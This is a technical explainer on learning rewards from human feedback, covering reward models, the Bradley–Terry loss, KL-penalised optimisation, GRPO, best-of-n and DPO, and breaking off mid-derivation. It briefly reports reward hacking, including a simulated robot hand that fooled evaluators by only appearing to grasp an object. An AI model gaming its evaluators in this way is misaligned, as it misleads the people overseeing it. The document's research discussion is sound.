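# Meta-learning of human-centred objectives: learning what people value from feedback and optimising for it

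## What does it mean to learn an objective from people?

Learning an objective from human feedback is a way to train an AI system on a task whose goal nobody can write down exactly. Developers collect people's judgements of the system's behaviour, fit a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the system to score well on that model. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers use to make their products helpful in open-ended conversation. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number for how well it did, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. A programmer normally writes the rule that produces this number, but in RLHF the second model learns the rule from people's stated preferences.

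Summarising a text is a typical case. Most readers can tell a good summary from a bad one, but few could state a rule for it that a computer could apply. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had language models summarise Reddit posts and judged each summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who reads only the summary. No program computes that. The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, but a summary can share many words with a good one and still get the point of the post wrong.

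The same difficulty arises with physical movement. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. An evaluator watched pairs of short clips and picked the one closer to a backflip. The robot needed about 900 of these choices, which took the evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, a formula that multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor depending on its height, its backward slide and the motion of its joints. The robot trained with this formula also flipped, but much less elegantly.

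The *policy* is the model in training, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output, such as a sentence or the movement of a joint. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. The *true objective* is what people actually value in the system's behaviour, which nobody can measure directly. A *proxy* is anything measurable that stands in for the true objective. ROUGE is a proxy for the quality of a summary, and the handwritten formula is a proxy for a good backflip. A model fitted to people's choices is also a proxy, though often a closer one. Stiennon and colleagues found that their model predicted human preferences better than ROUGE did, and that training against it produced summaries that people liked more.

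### The two stages

In the first stage, people see two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt *x* and an output *y* and returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*). They adjust the model until chosen outputs tend to score higher than rejected ones. In the second stage, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

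In the second stage, developers look for the policy with the highest average *r*(*x*, *y*), but people want the policy with the highest average *u*(*x*, *y*), where *u* is the true objective. Nobody knows *u*, and *r* is only an estimate of it from a limited number of choices. The choices are also second-hand. Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers to stand in for their own judgement of summaries. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Developers can collect comparisons again, using the new policy's outputs, and refit the reward model, which narrows the difference between *r* and *u* but doesn't eliminate it.

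Reward modelling can mean either the first stage or the whole procedure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for the whole procedure, which it splits into learning what to achieve (the "What?") and learning how to achieve it (the "How?"). It is clearer to call the first stage reward modelling and both stages together RLHF. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), separating the stages lets developers build the reward model with ordinary prediction methods, test it on its own, and train the policy on any number of examples that no person has looked at. Developers can also skip the reward model and train a policy directly on the comparisons, which has become common for language models.

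### Two senses of meta-learning

People sometimes describe all of this as meta-learning. In a loose sense, the term fits any system whose objective is itself learned, because one model learns what counts as good and another learns to produce it. RLHF is meta-learning in this sense by definition.

In machine learning the word usually has a stricter meaning: learning across many tasks how to learn a new one from few examples. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply it to preferences by treating each user as a separate task. Suppose a thousand users have each compared a few pairs of answers. An ordinary reward model pools the comparisons and learns something like the average taste. A separate model for each user would have too little data, and would latch on to accidents in it. The meta-learning system practises on one user after another, fitting itself to some of the user's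 choices and checking the fit against the rest. What it keeps is the starting point from which such quick fits work best, so that a few choices from a stranger are enough to adapt it. Ordinary RLHF does nothing of the kind. (There is a third use too. For Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, the thing to be found is the training formula itself, the one that fits a model to preference data.)

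Whether a system can learn a new person's preferences from a handful of examples is therefore a question about the strict sense. Most other questions about the method concern the loose sense: how judgements become a score, how far a policy can be optimised for that score before its behaviour gets worse, whether models learn to flatter their judges or to pursue the score itself, and what would make the score harder to game. These questions would all arise even if everyone wanted the same thing. Whose values the score reflects is also a question about the loose sense, although strict meta-learning offers one possible answer, which is to learn a different reward for each person.

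### Imitation, inference and checking

Imitation is the simplest alternative. Developers collect examples of people doing the task and train a model to reproduce them. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that, for summaries, this training doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples along with the good. In their tests, people preferred the output of a fairly small model trained on feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times the size. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries; in a comparison of larger models, length explained about a third of the gap. Imitation also needs someone who can do the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement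 Learning from Human Preferences*, aimed instead at tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. For example, anyone can see whether a robot with an inhuman body has landed a backflip, even though few people could steer it through one.

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but it uses them to infer the goal behind the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They identified its central difficulty as the large set of reward functions that fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Leike and colleagues added a practical objection. Telling a machine that you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making coffee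 at eight for several days while it watches. They nevertheless counted inverse reinforcement learning as one kind of reward modelling, with behaviour as the feedback, and the distinction between the two is not sharp. Comparisons also let people judge things they would never do themselves.

The third alternative uses no model of human judgement. For some tasks, such as doing arithmetic or writing code that must pass tests, a program can check the result. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RLHF is now used mainly for open-ended conversation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that checks give the same score every time, cost almost nothing and leave no doubt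 about what the training pushes towards, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can exploit. It recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible. Another reason for the shift, according to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), is that reward models had shown limited ability to drive improvement on hard reasoning problems.

A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), identifies noise and disagreement as the main problems with human judgements, while the main problem with checks is that positive results may be rare. A model that never solves the problem gets zero every time and has nothing to learn from. Checks also tend to measure quality narrowly. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, so a checkable reward is also a proxy, though a more clearly defined one. Developers don't have to choose between human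 judgements and checks. *Where and What to Reward?* reports that when one reward model scored both mathematics problems and chat prompts, the policy kept its gains in mathematics and also made most of the available gains in conversation.

### From Wiener to the first working systems

The worry that a machine will pursue the wrong goal is older than these methods. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had seen draughts-playing programs learn to beat the people who programmed them, and he expected machines to act faster than their owners could follow. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people cannot step in once such a machine is running, he wrote, they need to be sure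 beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not a showy imitation of it. Four decades later, Ng and Russell's formulation treated the purpose as something a machine could infer.

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, let people supply the objective by approving or disapproving of a program's actions. A trainer watched the program play Tetris and signalled good or bad moves. The program fitted a model of the trainer's approval and chose whichever move it predicted would earn the most. By its third game it was clearing about 66 lines, when the best of the self-taught programs in the comparison cleared 5. Its performance then levelled off, while one self-taught program reached more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, explained that the program maximised only immediate approval, on the assumption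 that the trainer had already weighed the long-term effects of each move. This may be why it stopped improving, since it could look no further ahead than the trainer did.

Later work moved that burden to the machine. Two groups independently introduced learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks, with people judging less than 1% of what the system did. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a companion account by the team's DeepMind members, stressed that the design separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour. The name RLHF came only in the early 2020s.

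### The 2018 agenda

Leike and colleagues turned this separation into a research programme. They asked how to create agents (systems that act over many steps) that behave as their user intends. Their answer rests on two explicit assumptions.

One assumption is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Its proponents noted that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning copes well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The analogy is weaker than it looks because training pushes a policy towards whatever outputs the reward model scores highest, including any that fool it, while nobody selects photographs of cats to fool a classifier. The proponents acknowledged that learned models are vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them, but did not think this contradicted the assumption.

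The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Peer reviewers can assess a research paper they could not have written. Leike and colleagues conceded an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as finding it, and suggested asking for an explanation as well. They proposed *recursive reward modeling* for results that are too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided. This method trains assistants on simpler tasks, then uses them to help people judge the harder one. A reader assessing a machine-written fantasy novel might have one assistant summarise the plot and another check the grammar. They left open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next.

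If both assumptions hold, a separate reward model has several advantages. People do not need to judge every action. Developers can tell whether a failure lies in the reward or in the policy, and can switch to a stronger learning algorithm. Users also do not have to work out which early move led to a good result, as TAMER's trainers did. Leike and colleagues proved that a suitable reward exists whenever aligned behaviour is possible, because the agent can be rewarded whenever its history so far is in the set of acceptable histories. As they acknowledged, the proof does not show how to learn such a reward from a realistic amount of data.

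They named five difficulties. The necessary feedback might cost too much. The reward model might be wrong about situations unlike those people had judged. The policy might find loopholes that earn a high score without serving the user, which is called *reward hacking*. They described loopholes in the learned reward as "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach. Some outcomes are too harmful to happen even once, such as an email that an assistant should never send, so the agent has to learn to avoid them without trying them. Finally, even if the first stage produced a correct reward, training might stall or explore too little and yield a bad policy, a problem called the *reward-result gap*.

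They deliberately left out the question of whose preferences the system should learn and how to weigh one person's against another's. They considered a single agent with a single user, and held that the method would work under any ethical view given enough feedback. In practice, the method was soon used beyond that case. Cai and colleagues observe that the usual approach assumes one standard for everybody and trains for preferences that are broadly acceptable.

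## How is human feedback turned into a reward model?

What a reward model can learn depends first on the kind of feedback developers ask people for. The most common kind is comparisons between outputs. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, comparisons are less prone to bias and inconsistency than ratings because the rater has something definite to judge against. But each comparison provides little information, and a reward model can easily attribute the preference to the wrong feature of the preferred output.

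A rating, such as seven out of ten, contains more information and applies to a single output. But raters have to use the scale consistently over hundreds of outputs, and one person's seven may be another's five. Thumbs up or down is the coarsest rating, and it can be hard to interpret because people tend to judge a system relative to what they expected of it. An answer that gets a thumbs-down from users of a good assistant may be better than one that gets a thumbs-up from users of a poor assistant.

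A demonstration singles out one behaviour from everything the person could have done, which rules out many possible goals at once. But people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A correction, such as pushing a robot's arm away from a vase or editing a draft, shows which way the system's current behaviour should change. People also give feedback without meaning to, for example when they click on a video or switch off a machine in a panic.

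### Feedback as a noisy choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a single way to interpret all these kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who has a reward function in mind and usually, but not always, picks an option that scores well on it. To interpret a new kind of feedback, a developer has to specify the options and which behaviour of the machine each one stands for.

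| Feedback | What the person chose from | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | The chosen one has the higher reward |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour they could have shown | This one scores at least as well as the rest |
| Correction | Every push they could have given | The corrected path beats the other possible corrections |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval | The behaviour was better or worse than expected |
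| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping here beats carrying on |

The probability that a person picks option *c* is

P(*c*) = exp(β · *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β · *r*(*c*′)),

where *r*(*c*) is the reward of the behaviour that *c* stands for, and the sum runs over all the options *c*′. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues showed that the formula assumes as little as possible about a person who, on average, comes within a fixed distance of the best available reward.

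A learner can start with many candidate reward functions and give more weight to those that make the observed choices probable. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by crossing a rug or going around it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one around the rug, the robot learns about the rug but nothing about the goal. The robot learns about both from a demonstration, since the person could also have walked somewhere other than the goal. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

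The method's weak point is that it relies on knowing which options the person chose from. In a comparison the developer knows them exactly, but in a demonstration the developer has to guess what else the person considered, and a bad guess leads to a wrong reward. People also don't always choose according to reward, as the method assumes. Milli (2022) examined several such cases in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*. The assumption still works fairly well when people choose examples in order to teach, but it fails when they give in to temptation. Someone may eat crisps whenever there are some in the house and still prefer not to have any there, and no record of what they eat will reveal this preference. Milli treated clicks and likes as noisy evidence of what users value, rather than assuming that each one was a sensible choice. She used one rare but clear signal, "don't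 show me this", to work out how well the others indicated value.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

When there are two options, A and B, and β is set to 1, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

Dividing top and bottom by exp(*r*(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)])).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that the higher-rated player wins. Equal ratings give 50%, and a larger gap gives a probability closer to 100%.

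To fit the scores, developers look for the reward model that makes the labels they collected most probable. They multiply together the predicted probabilities of all the observed choices, take the logarithm to turn the product into a sum, and flip the sign so that lower is better. Each comparison then contributes

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen))).

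Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. If a rater picks B, which the model gave a probability of 27%, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. If the rater picks A, the loss is about 0.31.

Training then raises the score of the chosen option and lowers the other, each by the step size times one minus the probability the model had given to that choice. Here that difference is 0.73, so with a step size of 0.5, B rises to 1.37 and A falls to 1.63, and the predicted preference for A drops from 73% to 57%. If the rater had agreed with the model, each score would have moved by only 0.13. Surprising labels therefore change the model most, even when they are mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random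 10% of the time. This keeps every prediction at or below 95%, which limits the penalty for a single mistaken label.

Training a real reward model changes the weights of a neural network rather than adjusting scores directly, so the scores of answers similar to those being compared also change. This allows a model trained on thousands of comparisons to score any output.

### What comparisons cannot show

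The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. If someone adds a constant *c*(*x*) to every score for prompt *x*, the constant cancels:

[*r*(*x*, A) + *c*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, B) + *c*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B).

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a geography question 5 and 4, and two attempts at a proof 3 and 2. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, subtracting 100 from both proof scores gives a new reward model with the same predictions and the same loss. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't help us distinguish the two models, so we can't conclude from these scores that the geography answers are better than the proofs.

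A high score also does not show that an answer is good. A rater who sees two broken proofs still picks the less broken one, and the label looks the same as it would for two excellent proofs. The data therefore do not establish a score above which an answer is acceptable. A developer who discards all training examples with scores below 3, across all prompts, assumes that a 3 means the same quality for every prompt, which the comparisons never measured. Scores may happen to be comparable across prompts because one network produces them all, but the loss does not enforce this.

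The gap between two answers' rewards reflects how consistently people prefer one answer. It equals how much better that answer is only if people's errors follow the assumed formula. If seven out of ten raters prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(7/3), about 0.85. If all ten prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even though they might prefer A only because it corrects one spelling mistake.

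The missing constant is harmless when training a policy, because the policy chooses among answers to a given prompt, and adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves the best one unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A reward model that ranks answers adequately may therefore still be unfit for certifying that an answer is good enough.

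### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons could replace a reward that programmers had written. They used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, and seven Atari games. The learning system was never given the built-in reward or the game score. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, called a tie, or said they couldn't tell. Each answer took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

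The researchers trained the policy, collected answers and refitted the reward model at the same time. They trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the built-in reward. When a program answered 1,400 comparisons by looking up the built-in reward, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the built-in one, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success later. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they were more useful because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

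Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system improved substantially on most games but often did worse than the same algorithm trained on the real score. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it did better than the algorithm trained on the score. An untrained player rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it scores almost nothing, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

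The contractors followed instructions rather than their own tastes. The instructions explained what counted as good in each task and, for several robots, how to break a tie. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can cheaply convey a goal somebody already has (about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage for an Atari game). They are weaker evidence that comparisons can uncover a goal nobody has stated. The researchers came closest to this with new behaviours that they judged themselves. Besides the backflip, they used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic.

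On the robotics tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to numerical scores, while on Atari neither was consistently better. The timing of the feedback mattered more than its type. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

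New comparisons could not fix every failure. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators approved, and the reward model correctly predicted their mistaken judgements. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, which solved the problem in this case.

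### Score heads and judges that write

Reward models for chatbots usually start as language models. In the most common design, developers remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a *score head*, a small layer that outputs one number. They then train the whole model with the Bradley–Terry loss. (Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, has no separate score head.)

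The alternative is a generative reward model, which keeps the ability to produce text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two versions. One derives the score from the probability that the model gives to a particular word, such as a label for "good". The other writes a critique of the answers before judging them. RM-R1, a judge from 2025, writes its own rubric and then evaluates the answers against it. According to *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), research has since moved towards ever longer reasoning, although the best form of reasoning depends on the task.

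Writing seems to help a reward model most when an answer needs working through. In *RM-R1* (2025), a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 84% on mathematics, compared with 60% for a score-head model with 340 billion. On chat, the judge scored 64% and the larger model 71%. Much of the judge's lead in mathematics came from starting with a model already trained on the output of a strong reasoning system. Another 7-billion judge in the same family, built on an ordinary chat model, scored 67% on mathematics. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long answers, found a similar split, with score heads mostly ahead overall and generative models ahead on reasoning.

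*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two designs. One model writes criteria, an evaluation of each answer and a mark out of ten. A second model reads all of this, and a score head computes the reward from the second model's internal state just before each mark, rather than using the written mark as the reward.

### Testing a reward model

An obvious way to test a reward model is to hold back some comparisons and count how many it gets right. *RewardBench* (2024) did this with prompts that each had one chosen and one rejected answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions, staying on topic, and ties. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Ties are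 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

Models scored about 20 points lower on this test than on its first version. The best model in mid-2025, a score-head model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84%, but only 66% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used the test to evaluate judges, leaving out the ties.

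A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in some uses much better than in others. One use is *best-of-n* sampling, in which a policy produces *n* answers and the reward model picks the one to keep. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, and benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the results. They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring models barely helped because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among leading models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

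Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. The further an answer's score is above the policy's average, the more training raises that answer's probability. If three typical answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order may be perfect, but training barely pushes the policy towards the best one. The strength of this push depends on *reward variance*, the spread of scores over the answers that the policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward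 model is always the best choice for it.

They checked this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters and a *gold reward*, a fixed scorer that stands in for the true objective. One of their reward models ranked every pair exactly as the gold reward did, but gave scores that were closer together. The policy improved more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Early in training, one of these less accurate models improved the policy more than the gold reward did. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with true improvement, while accuracy on a standard dataset had a correlation of −0.51. The negative correlation is partly due to the model with closely spaced scores, which the researchers built to make their point, and they don't claim that accuracy is harmful. Variance and accuracy combined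 had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94. In longer runs, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's. A single ranking of reward models can't capture this because it doesn't depend on the policy.

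### What the base model brings

Accuracy tests also miss preferences that did not come from the raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work on two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, the one built on Gemma had scored "Love" highest and the one built on Llama had scored "Freedom" highest.

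Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the original language models, before any training on preferences.

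They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. When each model went through a dataset of 77,000 comparisons twice, the gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training. Llama and Gemma came close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. The same number did not close the gap between Qwen, a third family of base models, and either of the others. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a training method designed to preserve the language model's original abilities.

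One plausible reason is that few comparisons in such datasets bear on whether love is greater than freedom. Where the labels don't settle a question, the scores stay close to their starting point in the base model. The main evidence comes from one-word answers, although earlier experiments with somewhat longer answers showed the same pattern. How strongly the bias affects full conversations is uncertain.

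## How is a model optimised against the learned reward?

Developers could train the policy simply to score as high as possible on the reward model. For each prompt, the best policy would then always give the one answer with the highest score. That answer might well be one that fools the reward model, which learned from comparisons between ordinary answers and can be badly wrong about unusual ones. Developers therefore usually penalise the policy for moving away from where it started. The standard objective is to find the policy π that maximises

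E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the expected proxy reward, the average score when prompts *x* come from the training set and the policy writes the answers *y*. In the second term, π₀ is the starting policy, usually a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers. The *KL divergence* measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones:

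KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)] over answers *y* that π writes.

If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the policy now gives only answers from the tenth of its old output that scored best, each of them has become ten times as probable, and the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. The number β sets the price of each unit of divergence. (It is unrelated to the β that measures how reliable a rater is.)

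The penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of output that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from giving the same few high-scoring answers every time (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). A small divergence also suggests that the policy has kept most of its earlier abilities (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, 2024). But the penalty doesn't correct the reward model, and it penalises a change that people want as much as an equally large change that exploits a flaw.

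Some researchers limit the divergence instead of penalising it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, maximise the proxy reward subject to a divergence of at most *K*. Both methods lead to the same kind of policy, with a larger *K* corresponding to a smaller β.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

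Σ π(*y*) · [*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))].

The policy that maximises it multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its scaled reward:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective makes π₀ cancel and leaves

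β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π\*.

Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2. With β = 1, the one-point gap multiplies the odds of B by exp(1), or about 2.7, and B's probability rises to 40%. With β = 0.25, the gap multiplies the odds by exp(4), or about 55, and B's probability rises to 93%. These increases are the same whether B is better or the reward model has overrated it by a point.

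The constant that we can't determine from comparisons also has no effect here, because it cancels when we divide by Z. An answer that the starting policy would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Z is a sum over every text the model could write, which is far too long to compute, so developers have to approximate π\* indirectly.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards π\* in many small steps. Early RLHF systems for language models mostly used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). Many developers have since adopted a simpler relative, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets it out, one GRPO step runs as follows:

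1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt in a batch. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA used 128 prompts per step and 16 answers to each.
2. The reward model scores every answer. Suppose that four answers to one prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6.
3. The algorithm turns each score into an *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Here the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.
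4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards π₀.

A technique called clipping limits the size of each step. The algorithm divides each word's new probability by its old one and stops giving credit for further change once the ratio leaves a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if the probability of a word in a good answer has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further brings no more credit until the next step.

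PPO also uses clipping but calculates the advantage differently. It trains a *critic*, typically as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and the advantage is how much the actual reward exceeds that prediction. GRPO doesn't train a critic, but it needs more answers per prompt because it compares each answer only with the others in its group. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the training loss.

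If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 produce the same advantages as 1, 2 and 3. This should reduce the slowdown that Razin and colleagues proved for closely spaced scores, but it also magnifies noise in the reward model's scores. The original formula can also favour longer answers, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. It averages over the words in each answer, so training lowers the probability of each word less in a long bad answer than in a short one. Answers can therefore get longer even if the reward model doesn't reward length.

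### Best-of-n

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers from the starting policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so it needs no further training. The procedure is in effect a new policy, and we can calculate how far it is from the starting one.

Rank all possible answers by score, and let *u* be the share of the starting policy's output that a given answer beats. For a single random answer, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, high values are more likely, and the probability density at *u* is *n* · *u*^(*n*−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is log *n* + (*n* − 1) · (average of log *u*). For the best of *n*, log *u* averages −1/*n*, so

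KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 4 this is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64. For *n* = 64 it is 4.159 − 0.984, or about 3.17, so sixteen times as many samples move the policy only about five times as far.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best of four samples is the better output 15 times out of 16, which gives a true divergence of 0.46. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, for any *n*, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when *n* is small and each output is improbable, as with long texts, because the same output then rarely appears twice.

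They also proved that the best of *n* answers beats a single answer from the starting policy at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward model. That is 80% for *n* = 4 and 98.5% for *n* = 64. Best-of-*n* does not reach π\* exactly, because it uses only the order of the scores and π\* also depends on the distances between them. In several experiments it nevertheless won more comparisons than reinforcement learning at a given divergence. Its drawback is that the model must write *n* answers to every question. Meta avoided this for Llama 2 by training the model on the winning answers.

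### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy, solved for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)] + β log Z(*x*).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the term β log Z(*x*), so it cancels, and with it the sum that nobody could compute. What remains is

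*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B) = β log[π\*(A|*x*) / π₀(A|*x*)] − β log[π\*(B|*x*) / π₀(B|*x*)].

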